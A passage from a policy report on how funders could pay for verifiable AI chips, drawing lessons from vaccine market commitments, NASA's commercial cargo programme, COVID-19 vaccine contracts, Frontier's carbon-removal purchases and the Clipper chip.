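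A ten-year price cap is too long for an AI chip, which will be obsolete well before then. The buyer could instead cap the supplier's price for the security feature and require the supplier to provide firmware updates for as long as the chips are in use. Otherwise, the supplier could sell the device cheaply and charge whatever it liked for the updates.

A commitment for chips would have to guarantee much larger orders. GSK and Pfizer could rely on Gavi's budget and on dozens of countries that wanted to protect their children. A company that makes tamper-proof usage logs might have no customer except the funder, so orders for 4.5% of its output would not persuade it to build anything. Staged payments could also help a small company that can't wait years for its first sale. DevelopmentAid's *Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance unveils plans for next 5-year period* describes a later Gavi scheme of about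 $1.2 billion that pays African vaccine manufacturers when they reach regulatory and supply milestones. A chip buyer could pay part of the money when a device passes its attack test and the rest as working units reach data centers.

Reserving money for later suppliers would reduce the risk of lock-in to the first design that passes, but would also weaken the incentive to be first.

The economists' defence of a generous price is harder to apply to AI chips. It depends on an estimate of how much health each dose provides, and nobody has a comparable estimate for a verifiable chip. Without one, a funder can't judge how much overpayment is worth accepting to avoid getting no chips.

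## NASA cargo flights and COVID-19 vaccines

Any manufacturer could apply to join the pneumococcal AMC, but none was paid until it delivered doses. In NASA's commercial cargo programme and the COVID-19 vaccine purchases of 2020, by contrast, the buyers chose particular companies, negotiated a separate contract with each, and often paid part of the cost before there was a product. Paying early helps small companies, but the buyer loses money if it chooses badly.

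### How NASA paid for a cargo service

By 2006 NASA was planning to retire the Space Shuttle, and no US company sold cargo flights to the International Space Station. *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services* (Hackler, 2014) describes NASA's plan to help companies develop rockets and cargo capsules and then buy flights from them.

NASA set aside $500 million for the first step. In August 2006 it signed agreements with Rocketplane Kistler and with SpaceX, then a four-year-old company with fewer than 100 employees. Each agreement listed milestones, such as design reviews, engine tests and demonstration flights. Every milestone had a fixed payment, criteria for success and a target date. If the work cost more than expected, the company paid the difference. Some milestones required the company to show that it had raised private money, and NASA scheduled these early so that it could end an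 agreement before spending much.

In December 2008 NASA signed fixed-price contracts for 20 cargo flights. Neither supplier's rocket had flown yet, so these contracts were much closer to an advance purchase commitment than the earlier development agreements. The Belfer Center brief calls the whole programme an advance market commitment, but NASA promised money only to the companies it had chosen.

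| Supplier | NASA's development payments | Company's own spending | 2008 contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | $396 million | About $454 million | $1.6 billion for 12 flights |
| Rocketplane Kistler | $32.1 million of a possible $207 million | Raised $200 million less than it needed | None |
| Orbital Sciences, which replaced Rocketplane Kistler in 2008 | $288 million | About $590 million | $1.9 billion for 8 flights |

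SpaceX reached the station in May 2012 and Orbital in September 2013, both two and a half to three years late. NASA had expected delays and let both companies continue because they were making progress.

The $500 million limit didn't last. After the US government cancelled the rockets meant to replace the Shuttle, NASA came to depend on the two companies, and Hackler writes that they had become "too important to fail". Congress added $300 million, and each company received $118 million of it. Some of this paid for tests the companies had wanted from the start but left out to save money. A chip buyer could end up in the same position if it built an inspection system around one company's device.

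Even simple milestones sometimes needed judgement. One of Orbital's payments was due when it finished assembling the first stage of its rocket. Orbital then changed the order of work and attached parts of the second stage before the first was complete. NASA could have made Orbital take the rocket apart to meet the milestone as written, but it inspected the hardware and accepted records showing that the remaining parts were ready. A milestone such as "the enclosure resists attack" would be much easier to dispute.

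NASA managed the programme with at most 14 of its own staff, but it could call on more than 100 specialists across the agency to review designs and solve problems. A chip buyer would find this hard to copy because experts in AI verification are scarce.

### Why Rocketplane Kistler failed

Rocketplane Kistler looked like the technically safer choice. Its predecessor, Kistler Aerospace, had finished 85% of the rocket's design and 75% of its hardware by 2004. But Kistler Aerospace had filed for bankruptcy in 2003 with more than $600 million of debt, and NASA knew finances were the new company's weak point.

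The company passed its first two technical milestones on time. It then had to raise $500 million by May 2007. It found $300 million, and NASA extended the deadline for the rest to July. When the company missed that deadline, NASA gave 30 days' notice and ended the agreement in October. Four days later, NASA opened a competition for the unspent money, and Orbital won.

The company blamed NASA for refusing to guarantee that it would buy any flights. In the summer of 2007, NASA indicated that it planned to commit to only three, too few to interest investors. NASA had also just extended its contract with the Russian space agency by $719 million, which made it look less likely to need an American supplier. Eighteen months later, NASA ordered 20 flights for $3.5 billion.

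This explanation is self-serving but plausible. Investors had little reason to pay for a rocket whose main customer hadn't promised to use it. But the US mortgage crisis was starting at the same time, and SpaceX raised money without any guarantee, helped by its founder's fortune and contacts. Milestone payments were enough for a company with other sources of money, whereas Rocketplane Kistler may have needed a purchase contract as well. Most start-ups making security hardware for AI chips would probably be in Rocketplane Kistler's position, because they have few other customers.

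### Paying Orbital before it had flown

NASA also paid for work in advance under its purchase contracts. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Commercial Cargo* (2013) found that Orbital was on track to receive up to 70% of the money for six of its eight flights before its demonstration flight. The inspector general thought NASA had paid about $150 million too early, since a failed demonstration could have forced Orbital to redesign hardware it was already building.

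NASA replied that waiting was riskier. If Orbital had built nothing until after the demonstration, the station might have run short of supplies. The demonstration's success doesn't show that the early payments were wise. Orbital's flights were already running late, so NASA could have delayed some payments without delaying the flights.

Each supplier later lost a cargo flight, and NASA still paid nearly the full price for both flights, according to Zapata's *An Assessment of Cost Improvements in the NASA COTS/CRS Program*. Orbital recovered by launching its capsule on another company's rocket at no extra charge. With two suppliers, NASA also had another way to send cargo while one dealt with a failure.

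### How much cheaper was the Falcon 9?

Much of the programme's reputation comes from the low cost of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. SpaceX spent about $390 million developing it, including $90 million on the smaller Falcon 1. According to a NASA report quoted by Zapata, a NASA analyst, the agency verified these costs. In *Statement on Launch Costs from SpaceX CEO Elon Musk*, Musk gives a similar figure of just over $300 million for the Falcon 9 alone. Zapata estimates that a traditional programme would have cost at least four times as much, and perhaps ten times.

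The comparison depends on a NASA model that predicts the cost of a new project from its technical features and the costs of past projects. NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) gives two sets of results:

| Estimate | Traditional NASA programme | Commercial-style programme |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate, 2010 | $3,977 million | $1,695 million |
| Revised estimate, after a visit to SpaceX | $1,383 million | $443 million |

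After the visit, NASA cut its traditional estimate by nearly two thirds. It had learned that SpaceX was reusing more of the Falcon 1 than NASA had assumed, and that NASA had entered some of the rocket's weights under the wrong headings. The revised figure is about 3.5 times what SpaceX spent. Zapata's range matches the first estimates, and its lower end is the model's prediction for a commercial-style programme, not a traditional one.

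Even the revised comparison is doubtful, because the traditional estimate includes $483 million for the contractor's fee, programme support and unexpected problems, while the fixed-price estimate includes nothing for these. That is about half of the difference between the two estimates.

McAfee, Culver and Naderi (2011), in *NASA Air Force Cost Model (NAFCOM)*, report that the model's database covered 149 missions but no commercial projects. The commercial-style estimate came within 13% of the figure for SpaceX's agreement with NASA, but this was not an independent test, because NASA chose the model's settings after seeing SpaceX's data.

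The Falcon 9 still very likely cost much less than a traditional NASA rocket would have. It is unclear how much of the saving came from the type of contract, and NASA did not analyse the difference in detail. SpaceX credited its small workforce and the fact that it made parts itself. It estimated that every dollar of work it subcontracted ended up costing $3 to $5.

By mid-2017, NASA had paid Orbital, which worked under similar agreements, about $135,000 per kilogram of cargo delivered, compared with $89,000 for SpaceX. Zapata estimates that the Shuttle would have cost about $272,000 per kilogram if it had flown twice a year to deliver similar amounts. Both suppliers therefore seem to have saved NASA money, but a chip buyer shouldn't expect a fixed-price contract alone to save as much as SpaceX's did.

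### Why governments paid for vaccine factories before trial results

A vaccine maker normally waits for trial results before building a large factory, because the factory may be worth little if the vaccine fails. Suppose a factory costs $300 million and the vaccine has a one-in-three chance of success. A company that builds before the results needs to earn $900 million from a successful vaccine to justify the cost. If it waits for the results, it needs to earn only $300 million, but the first doses arrive months later.

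In a pandemic those months are extremely valuable. The slides for *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (2021) estimate that COVID-19 was killing about 300,000 people a month and reducing world output by about $500 billion a month. At that rate, ending the pandemic one day sooner would have saved about $16 billion of output. A vaccine maker could collect only a tiny part of this, since no government would let it charge that much. Governments therefore had good reason to pay for factories that might never be used.

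They also had good reason to back several vaccines. If six vaccines each have a one-in-three chance of success and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (2/3)<sup>6</sup>, or about 91%. But vaccines that work the same way may fail for the same reason. Operation Warp Speed, the US vaccine programme, reduced this risk by choosing vaccines based on different technologies, as GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) explains.

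By October 15, 2020, the programme had committed more than $10 billion to six vaccines, according to GAO, the auditor that works for Congress. The companies and the US government announced these main awards that year:

| Company | US commitment in 2020 | Doses | First US authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderna | About $2.5 billion, including $955 million for development | 100 million | December 2020 |
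| Sanofi and GSK | Up to $2.1 billion | 100 million | None |
| Pfizer and BioNTech | $1.95 billion | 100 million | December 2020 |
| Novavax | $1.6 billion | 100 million | July 2022 |
| Johnson & Johnson | About $1.5 billion, including $456 million for development | 100 million | February 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | Up to $1.2 billion | 300 million | None |

The contracts divided the risk differently. Pfizer paid for its own trials and factories, and the government owed it nothing until it delivered authorised doses. Moderna received push funding for its trials as well as an order. The Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* lists research and factory capacity among the things the government funded. The Belfer Center brief's statement that the government paid companies only if their vaccines had passed clinical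 trials therefore describes Pfizer's contract, not the whole programme.

The programme is therefore weak evidence that pull funding works by itself. Pfizer's success shows that a large, rich company may need only an order. But Moderna had never sold a product, and nobody knows whether it could have moved as fast without the development money.

### What the extra capacity was worth

Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) sum up the case for building capacity early as "capacity equals speed" in *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply*. A larger factory produces more doses in total and allows a given number of people to be vaccinated sooner.

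*Market Design to Accelerate Vaccine Supply* (2021), a Marginal Revolution post by one of the paper's co-authors, reports the paper's estimate that capacity for 3 billion vaccine courses in 2021 was worth about $17.4 trillion, or $5,800 per course. The US paid Pfizer $39 per two-dose course in its first order.

The $5,800 average includes early courses that were worth much more than later ones. Going from 2 billion courses to 3 billion was worth $2.4 trillion, or $2,400 per course, so the first 2 billion were worth about $7,500 each. By March 2021, the team valued additional capacity at $600 to $1,000 per course in its slides. Even these later courses were worth far more than they cost, but a buyer that applied the average to them would have overestimated their value by a factor of about six to ten.

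These estimates measure what capacity was worth, not how much of it the contracts created. Marginal Revolution says only that the commitments were worth $2.4 trillion if they were responsible for the third billion. The economists had also advised governments to spend more on vaccine capacity, so they had a stake in the answer. But even if the contracts were responsible for only 2% of the third billion, they were worth $48 billion, more than twice the roughly $20 billion that Marginal Revolution estimates governments spent on vaccines.

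The same argument is harder to make for verifiable chips, whose value nobody has estimated. It would be strongest if governments had agreed to limits on AI and needed equipment to check compliance by a set date. A buyer might then pay a company to start manufacturing network taps while experts were still trying to break the design. Without such a deadline, it would usually be better to finish the tests first, since a flaw could make the entire stock worthless.

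### The UK's cancelled order from Valneva

In September 2020 the UK government ordered 60 million doses of a vaccine that the French company Valneva was developing and agreed to help pay for a factory in Scotland. It later raised the order to 100 million doses. Valneva expected the deal to be worth up to €1.4 billion, including options for more doses.

The UK government cancelled its contract with Valneva in September 2021, accusing the company of breaching its obligations, which Valneva denied. By then the UK had plenty of other vaccines. The health secretary told Parliament that Valneva's vaccine would not have won approval, a statement he later corrected. About five weeks after the cancellation, Valneva announced good results from its main trial, and the UK regulator approved the vaccine in April 2022.

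The two sides reached a settlement in June 2022, without any public ruling on whether Valneva had broken the contract. Valneva's 2021 accounts included about €250 million of revenue from the cancelled deal, so the advance payments had protected it from some of the loss. But the company had planned its factory around the cancelled order.

The government may have had good legal grounds, and it was reasonable not to want 100 million doses that it didn't need. But the timing gives future suppliers reason to worry that they could do the research, produce a vaccine that works and still lose their main customer. This is a form of the hold-up problem, and it makes later commitments more expensive. Suppose a company has to spend $100 million on a security device with a 50% chance of passing its tests. If it trusts the buyer completely, it needs a payoff of $200 million. If it thinks there is a 25%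 chance that the buyer will cancel even if the device passes, it needs $267 million.

A buyer could reduce this cost by agreeing in advance on a cancellation fee that rises as the supplier spends more. The buyer could then leave if its needs changed, and the supplier could show its investors the minimum it would receive. The contract should also specify who decides whether the supplier has breached it, since a buyer that no longer wants the product has a reason to find one.

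### Gavi, Novavax and the $700 million advance

By contrast, Gavi wanted its money back from Novavax. In May 2021 it agreed to buy 350 million doses of the company's vaccine for the COVAX programme. It paid $700 million in advance, or $2 a dose. Half was due only after WHO authorised the vaccine for emergency use, which it did in December 2021, months later than Novavax had originally hoped.

By 2022, COVAX had more vaccine than countries wanted, and Gavi ordered only about 2 million doses from Novavax. In November, Novavax terminated the agreement, saying that Gavi had failed to buy what it had promised. Gavi said that Novavax had breached the agreement and went to arbitration in January 2023 to recover the advance. A month later, Novavax warned that it might not be able to stay in business.

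Gavi and Novavax settled in February 2024, before the arbitrators ruled. Novavax agreed to pay $75 million immediately and up to $80 million a year until the end of 2028, for a maximum of $475 million. It could reduce the yearly payments by supplying vaccines to poorer countries, and it offered up to $225 million of credit towards further supplies. Gavi could recover at most about two thirds of its advance in cash, over nearly five years.

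An advance is useful to a small company because the company can spend it, but once spent, the money is hard to recover. Even with a right to a refund, a buyer can recover only what the supplier is able to pay. If Gavi had pushed for immediate repayment in full, it might have bankrupted Novavax and recovered less.

The contract for a chip device should therefore separate money for building capacity from money for devices. The capacity money would become nonrefundable once the supplier had built and demonstrated the production line. The buyer could keep the device money in escrow and release it as working devices arrived. The contract would also need a date after which the buyer could leave if the supplier was late, because a device delayed by two years might no longer fit the servers that companies are buying, even if it eventually passes every test.

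NASA's milestone payments avoided most of these problems. When NASA dropped Rocketplane Kistler, the company had clearly missed a written target and had already been paid for the work it completed. NASA lost $32.1 million but kept the other $175 million. The company unsuccessfully challenged the competition to replace it, but it had received no advance for the two sides to dispute.

### Choosing suppliers early

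Contracts with named companies let a buyer start quickly and take on risks that a small company couldn't bear alone. But the buyer has to judge which companies will succeed with little evidence, and both programmes show how hard that is. When 21 companies applied for NASA's money in 2006, Orbital was not among the six finalists. NASA chose Rocketplane Kistler instead, and Orbital got its chance only because Rocketplane Kistler failed. Two of the six vaccines in Operation Warp Speed never received US authorisation, and a third arrived 19 months after the first.

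Both buyers could withstand these mistakes because they had backed more than one supplier. NASA lost less money because it paid in stages. A funder with $100 million for verifiable chips could do both by paying three teams for early milestones and saving most of the money for whichever designs survived an attack.

With an open AMC, the funder doesn't have to choose companies in advance, but every company has to pay for its own development until the first sale. GSK and Pfizer could do that easily, while a start-up making tamper-resistant enclosures probably couldn't. A funder could combine the two approaches by giving development money to a few teams and then letting any company compete for the purchase. NASA came close to this in 2008, when it let PlanetSpace bid for the cargo contracts even though the company had received no development money from the programme. PlanetSpace lost to SpaceX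 and Orbital, the two companies whose rockets NASA was already helping to pay for.

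## Frontier and the purchase of carbon removal

Frontier buys carbon removal by giving young companies small advances and offering the successful ones much larger orders. These suppliers take carbon dioxide out of the air and store it. The payments company Stripe launched Frontier in April 2022 with Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and the consultancy McKinsey. In the launch announcement, Alphabet said the founders planned to spend $925 million over nine years. Four more companies joined a year later and raised total pledges above $1 billion, according to ESG Today's *Carbon Removal Buyers Group Frontier Announces First $53 Million Offtake Agreement*.

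### How the pool works

Each buyer decides how much to spend in a year. Frontier adds up these amounts, chooses suppliers with advice from more than 60 outside reviewers, and arranges the contracts. When a supplier has removed the carbon, the buyers receive the tons and can count them against their emissions. Frontier's *An advance market commitment to buy $1.8B of permanent carbon removal* states that Stripe owns Frontier outright and that the founders sit on Frontier's board.

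Pooling lets many companies share one team of experts. Frontier has examined more than 500 suppliers, which few of its members could have done alone. A company can also buy a share of the portfolio for a 3% fee, with no minimum order, according to Frontier's *How to participate*.

Frontier works more like NASA's cargo programme than an AMC, although it calls itself one. Meeting all the criteria does not entitle a supplier to a contract, and Frontier agrees a separate price with each supplier. There is no general cap on later prices. Frontier's staff select the suppliers, whereas Gavi let an independent committee decide which were eligible.

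Frontier's *Apply* sets out the main criteria for a carbon removal method. The method must store carbon for more than 1,000 years and have "a path" to costing less than $100 a ton and to removing more than half a billion tons a year. Nobody can test in advance whether a method will reach that cost and scale, so the last two criteria depend on judgement, and Frontier applies them flexibly. For example, it buys direct air capture, which uses machines to filter carbon dioxide from the air, although its *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026) estimates that this will cost $200 to $300 a ton even at large scale.

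Frontier excludes biochar, a form of charcoal that farmers mix into soil. Biochar is among the cheapest methods of durable carbon removal, and it made up 80% of what suppliers delivered in 2025, according to *Durable CDR Market Update* (Rink, 2026). Frontier excludes it because biochar already has other customers, and Frontier wants to develop methods that could become very large rather than buy as many tons as possible.

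### Two contracts for two stages

| | Prepurchase | Offtake |
|---|---|---|
| Usual size | $250,000 to $1.5 million | $10 million to $50 million |
| When the supplier gets the money | Before it removes any carbon | When it delivers, at an agreed price per ton |
| Evidence the supplier needs | Laboratory results | A working pilot in real conditions |
| Expected delivery | First tons within about one to two years | At least 10,000 tons within five years |

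A prepurchase is effectively push funding, because the supplier keeps the money whether or not it succeeds. An offtake is an advance purchase commitment, and most of the money goes to offtakes. In its annual letter, Frontier (2026) reported signing $264 million of contracts in 2025, of which $254 million was for offtakes.

Prepurchases help Frontier decide which companies should get larger offtake contracts. Vaulted Deep, which injects organic waste deep underground, received a prepurchase for 1,666 tons in September 2023 and delivered all of them. Frontier's buyers then agreed to pay it $58.3 million for 152,480 tons, as Bioenergy News' *Frontier facilitates $58.3m biomass carbon removal and storage deal with Vaulted Deep* reports. Four of the first seven companies with offtakes had already sold a prepurchase to Frontier or Stripe, according to Latitude Media's *Is Frontier succeeding in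 creating demand for carbon removal*.

Frontier's best evidence of additionality is that it often buys first. By the end of 2024, its buyers had been the first customer for 26 of 33 companies with prepurchases and the first to sign an offtake with nine of 11, according to an earlier letter from Frontier (2025). A company with no other customers probably needed the order. But Microsoft was buying far more carbon removal at the time, and some of these companies might have found another customer within a year.

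### What the pool has bought

Frontier's *Progress* (2026) gives these totals as of October 2026:

| | Since 2022 | Since November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of contracts | $679 million | $101 million |
| Tons contracted | 1,835,427 | 243,300 |
| Tons delivered | 91,837 | 63,800 |

Suppliers have delivered 5% of the tons they sold. This is partly by design, because many of the contracts run until 2030. But Frontier reported in its annual letter that many companies delivered late or fell short in 2025. Some had trouble keeping their equipment working as they scaled up, some waited for underground storage to open, and others waited for verification.

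To deliver the rest by the end of 2030, suppliers would have to average more than 400,000 tons a year, about six times their recent rate. This is possible, because in 2024 and 2025 they started building plants with a combined capacity of about 2 million tons a year. But *The State of CDR* (2026), a review by academic researchers, finds that the industry has built only 20% of its planned capacity in recent years. At that rate, the new plants would remove about 400,000 tons a year, which would be just about enough if Frontier's buyers received all of it, but the suppliers have other customers too.

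Some suppliers shut down, as the ocean carbon removal company Running Tide did in 2024. American University's *Observations from CDR in 2025* (2026) raises the concern that its closure affected investment in other marine projects. When a supplier with an offtake agreement fails, its buyers lose time but keep their money. At the average contract price, the tons delivered so far are worth about $34 million, so most of the $679 million is still unspent.

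That average price is $370 a ton, nearly four times the $100 target, and prices vary widely by method. Phlair's direct air capture costs $651 a ton, while NULIFE, which turns waste into oil and stores it in salt caverns, charges $362. *Voluntary demand for Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Johnstone, Probst and colleagues, 2026) reports similar averages for the wider market in 2025, $593 for direct air capture and $362 for bio-oil, though it draws on few public prices. Its average for direct air capture was only $315 in 2024. Rink doesn't expect prices in general to fall to $100. Four years of advance purchases have produced many new suppliers, but there is little sign yet that they have made carbon removal cheap.

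### When the largest buyer slowed down

Microsoft buys carbon removal for itself and isn't a member of Frontier. Johnstone and colleagues find that it bought 82% of the tons contracted in 2024 and 2025 from newer methods such as direct air capture and biochar. In April 2026 its staff began telling developers that purchases were on hold, in one case giving financial reasons, according to the Miami Herald's *Microsoft staff tell carbon removal projects that deals paused*. Microsoft replied that its programme "has not ended", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Rejects Speculation It’s Axing Its Carbon Business* (2026).

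By mid-July 2026, Microsoft had bought 8.55 million tons of carbon removal, about 80% less than in the same period of 2025, and sales across the whole market were down 66%. ESG Post's *Microsoft reduces carbon removal credit purchases by 80%* (2026) links Microsoft's cut to its spending on AI infrastructure. Microsoft spent $41 billion on that infrastructure between April and June, according to Loupia's *Microsoft investit davantage dans une IA polluante* (2026).

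Other buyers did not fill the gap in the more expensive methods. According to Sylvera's *Carbon Market Data Snapshot Q2 2026* (2026), Microsoft's orders from power plants that burn plant matter and store the carbon dioxide fell from 13.3 million tons to 1.28 million, while everyone else's stayed at about 0.8 million. Orders for direct air capture fell by 93%. Rink's data are somewhat more encouraging. Purchases by companies other than Microsoft and Frontier's members more than doubled each year on average from 2021 to 2025. Those buyers had signed for only 17% of the tons but had received 90% of the deliveries, so suppliers that were already delivering depended on Microsoft much less than those still planning their plants.

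Microsoft had never promised to keep buying, so a supplier that had planned a factory around its next order had no legal claim to that order. The deals Microsoft shelved were still under negotiation, according to Bloomberg's *How Microsoft Spooked the Global Carbon Removal Market* (2026), although at least one other developer was told to check its existing contract in case Microsoft tried to end it.

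A pledge to Frontier is firmer than a habit of buying, but a supplier can't enforce it without a signed contract. In June 2026, two months after Microsoft's pause, Stripe, Google, Shopify, Salesforce, H&M and the AI company Anthropic pledged another $915 million. This should bring total pledges to more than $1.9 billion, but Frontier gives the total as $1.8 billion and no longer lists Meta as a member, which suggests but doesn't prove that Meta has reduced its pledge. *Meta rethinks its 2030 climate goal as AI emissions soar* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Meta is reconsidering one of its main climate promises. Frontier has also signed contracts more slowly, with $101 million in roughly the past 11 months compared with $264 million in 2025, though it now plans fewer and larger deals, so the value of its contracts may rise in jumps.

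Frontier doesn't disclose what each company contributes (CNA, *科技巨頭押寶碳移除 Frontier聯盟加碼注資*, 2026), so outsiders can't tell how much the pool depends on one or two members. Most of the large contributors are technology companies, so a fall in that industry's profits could affect several of them at once. A private pool for verifiable chips would have the same weakness, probably to a greater degree, because its natural members are the five hyperscalers and a few AI developers, and they would be paying for a feature that lets outsiders check on them. The pool would need its members' money in escrow, or at least signed contracts for the full amount, before a supplier could safely build a factory.

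Governments may eventually provide steadier demand. On December 2, 2026, the European Commission announced its own buyers' club, with signed or planned purchases worth more than €120 million from 13 projects (European Commission, *Commission mobilises first coalition of corporate buyers*, 2026). The US government, by contrast, has delayed its own purchasing prize (Schumer, *As the US Carbon Dioxide Removal Market Retreats, Other Governments Step Up*, 2026). Frontier now favours projects in places where removal is likely to be funded by law after Frontier's contracts end. A chip buyer could similarly prioritise devices that a later mandate might require.

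### Paying for a ton that nobody can see

A company that buys carbon removal receives nothing it can weigh or inspect, whereas NASA could count the kilograms of cargo that reached the space station. The supplier calculates how much carbon dioxide it has removed, using a written method called a protocol, and the company pays for that amount. An independent registry checks the supplier's data against the protocol and issues a credit for each ton.

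For some methods, the reported amount of carbon removed is fairly easy to trust. NULIFE can weigh the oil it puts into a cavern and test how much carbon it contains. Other methods work in the open, where suppliers can't measure the total directly and have to combine samples with models of the soil or the ocean. Eion spreads crushed rock on farmland, where it reacts with carbon dioxide over time, and Planetary adds alkaline minerals to seawater so that the sea absorbs more carbon dioxide.

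When Frontier started, there were no independent registries or protocols for permanent removal. Frontier's *Accelerating research and innovation for high-potential carbon removal approaches* describes measurement in open systems at the time as a "wild west". Frontier didn't wait for the rules. It required only that a method have a path to rigorous measurement, and it used its two contracts to move suppliers along that path:

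1. A company that wants a prepurchase proposes its own way of measuring and explains how the project will reduce the uncertainty. The buyers are therefore paying for data as well as tons.
2. A company that wants an offtake needs a full protocol and must already be talking to an organisation that issues credits.
3. The company then sells fewer tons than it expects to remove, to allow for whatever uncertainty is left. If it expects to remove 10,000 tons but the measurement could be 20% too high, for instance, it might sell only 8,000.

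The first verified tons of carbon removal from closed systems came in 2023 and 2024, and the first from open systems in 2025. Planetary's pilot produced the first verified tons from seawater. In August 2025 Frontier's buyers agreed to pay Planetary $31.3 million for more removal, and Frontier (2025) cited the company's own measurement and safety protocols as a reason for choosing it. Suppliers helped write the rules because hardly anyone else had the necessary data.

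The obvious objection to those rules is that a supplier earns more if its protocol counts carbon removal generously, and a buyer that wants to report lower emissions loses nothing. Johnstone and colleagues point out that independent scientific assessments of how these methods perform in practice are still limited, and that large uncertainties remain for rock and seawater methods. It is also uncertain how much carbon dioxide energy-intensive methods such as direct air capture emit over their life cycle.

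Plant-based methods raise other doubts, such as whether growing the plants damages ecosystems or food supplies. Older carbon credits had systemic quality problems, and Johnstone and colleagues think it is unclear whether new standards, rating agencies and buyers' groups such as Frontier will solve them. Their criticism means that a verified ton from a field or the sea is an estimate made under new rules. Frontier's count of 91,837 tons delivered could change as the science improves, though the criticism doesn't show that the count is wrong.

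### Why a security test is harder

A cloud company can't tell by looking at an enclosure whether a good laboratory could open it undetected, just as a buyer of carbon removal can't see whether a ton of carbon dioxide has been removed. The cloud company would therefore also have to pay based on a test. Frontier's experience shows that companies will pay on this basis while the tests are still immature.

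Verifying a chip differs from measuring carbon removal because the chip's owner may try to defeat the test. The owner can read the specification and look for an attack it doesn't cover, so a device could pass 1,000 routine tests and still fail against the first skilled attacker. Crushed rock reacts at the same speed whether or not anyone has published a protocol, so better measurement steadily reduces the error. For example, taking four times as many random soil samples roughly halves the sampling error.

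Frontier's discount for uncertainty doesn't work for chips either. If a measurement may be 20% too high, a buyer can pay for 20% fewer tons. But an enclosure that stops 80% of known attacks isn't worth 80% of the price, because the owner will choose one of the attacks that work.

Carbon suppliers can also cheat, for example by sampling only their best fields or exaggerating how much rock they spread. But an auditor can test other fields with its own instruments, and the soil doesn't change when an auditor visits. A chip's owner, by contrast, controls the hardware that produces the evidence.

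Mistakes are also easier to repair in carbon removal than in chip verification. If scientists discover that a protocol overstates removal by 10%, the registry can correct the count and the supplier can make up the missing tons. But if someone finds a way to extract the keys from one chip, every chip of that design may be vulnerable, and an inspector may not know which past reports from those chips were true.

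A chip buyer could still use Frontier's two contracts in the same order. The prepurchase would pay for a few prototypes and a team to attack them, and the results would help experts write the specification. The buyer would then place the large order only for a design that had survived the attacks. Basic attestation could skip the prepurchase, since a buyer can already test it. For tamper resistance, the buyer would have to keep paying for new attacks throughout the contract, because attackers will keep improving after the device has passed.

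## The Clipper chip and the Trusted Platform Module

Frontier's members buy carbon removal that nobody else has to use, but a government that buys security hardware often wants others to use it too. In 1993 the US government ordered several thousand telephone devices containing an encryption chip called Clipper, hoping companies would follow, but very few did. In 2007 the Department of Defense began requiring a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip, in its new computers. TPMs are now standard in PCs, although many probably went mostly unused for years.

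### How key escrow worked

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that plugged into an ordinary telephone and encrypted calls. The US government worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls that the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly drew up plans for a different encryption system and that the government persuaded AT&T to adopt it. Blaze was a researcher at AT&T when the government announced the plan.

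The new system relied on key escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the key to someone else's encrypted messages. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes the steps:

1. The factory would give each Clipper chip a permanent secret key. Two government agencies would each hold half of the information needed to reconstruct it.
2. For each call, the two telephones would agree on a temporary key and encrypt the conversation with it.
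3. The chip would send a copy of the temporary key along with the call, encrypted with its permanent key, together with its serial number.
4. Police with a court order would use the serial number to get both halves of the permanent key, recover the temporary key and listen to the call.

The NSA's algorithm, Skipjack, used an 80-bit key, compared with 56 bits for DES, the published standard used in AT&T's original device. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so Skipjack had about 17 million times as many for an attacker to try. Most telephone calls had no encryption, so Clipper would have made them more private, though less private than the same encryption without escrow.

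### An order meant to create a market

In April 1993, the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) presented Clipper as a voluntary programme and promised that the Attorney General would soon buy "several thousand" devices. Two months earlier, FBI director Sessions had estimated in *Clipper Encryption* (1993) that 9,000 devices would cost about $9 million. At $1,000 each, they were half the price of the secure telephones the FBI was already buying.

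Officials told the National Research Council that they had chosen to influence the market instead of asking Congress to outlaw other encryption. They hoped government demand would allow larger-scale production, which would lower the price and attract other customers. They also expected that companies that bought Clipper telephones to talk to the government would use them to talk to each other.

The order led AT&T to put Clipper in its device and recall the DES version, which soon disappeared from the market. But Blaze notes that no other company ever produced a full product based on Clipper.

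It didn't work on customers. By early 1996, AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 devices in the product line, including models without a Clipper chip. The FBI bought about 9,000 Clipper devices. If the total includes them, everyone else bought only 1,000 to 6,000 devices of any kind in nearly three years. According to the National Research Council, the model that offered only Clipper encryption went mainly to the US government. AT&T didn't feature the chip in its product literature, so customers had to know to ask about it.

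Even the government seems to have made little use of the devices it bought. *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, a photo caption by Blaze, reports that most of them sat unopened in storage for over ten years. Blaze was a prominent critic of Clipper, but weak sales outside the government broadly support his account.

The government placed a much larger order for a related product, the Fortezza card, which plugged into a computer and used the same escrow system. In one solicitation, the NSA sought 750,000 cards, and a supplier agreed to charge $69 each. Netscape and Oracle planned to support the card in their software. The National Research Council thought the military order might lower costs enough to bring in commercial software companies, but Fortezza remained largely a government product. A large order can lower the price of security hardware and interest other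 suppliers, but customers still need a reason to want the hardware.

### Why so few others bought Clipper

The government kept Skipjack secret, partly so that foreign adversaries wouldn't learn from it. The few outside experts it invited to examine the algorithm found no serious shortcut for breaking it, but they had limited time and resources. Everyone else had to trust the NSA. Secrecy also required putting the algorithm in tamper-resistant hardware, at a time when ordinary software could increasingly encrypt calls at almost no extra cost. Blaze thinks the market would have rejected Clipper for this reason even if people had trusted it.

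Civil-liberties groups objected to the government holding keys to private conversations, and critics pointed out that the stored keys would attract thieves. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) records that more than 50,000 people responded to a petition against Clipper, and that a federal advisory board passed two critical resolutions. During a formal comment period, the government received about 300 letters against the proposed standard and two in favour. It adopted the standard anyway in February 1994.

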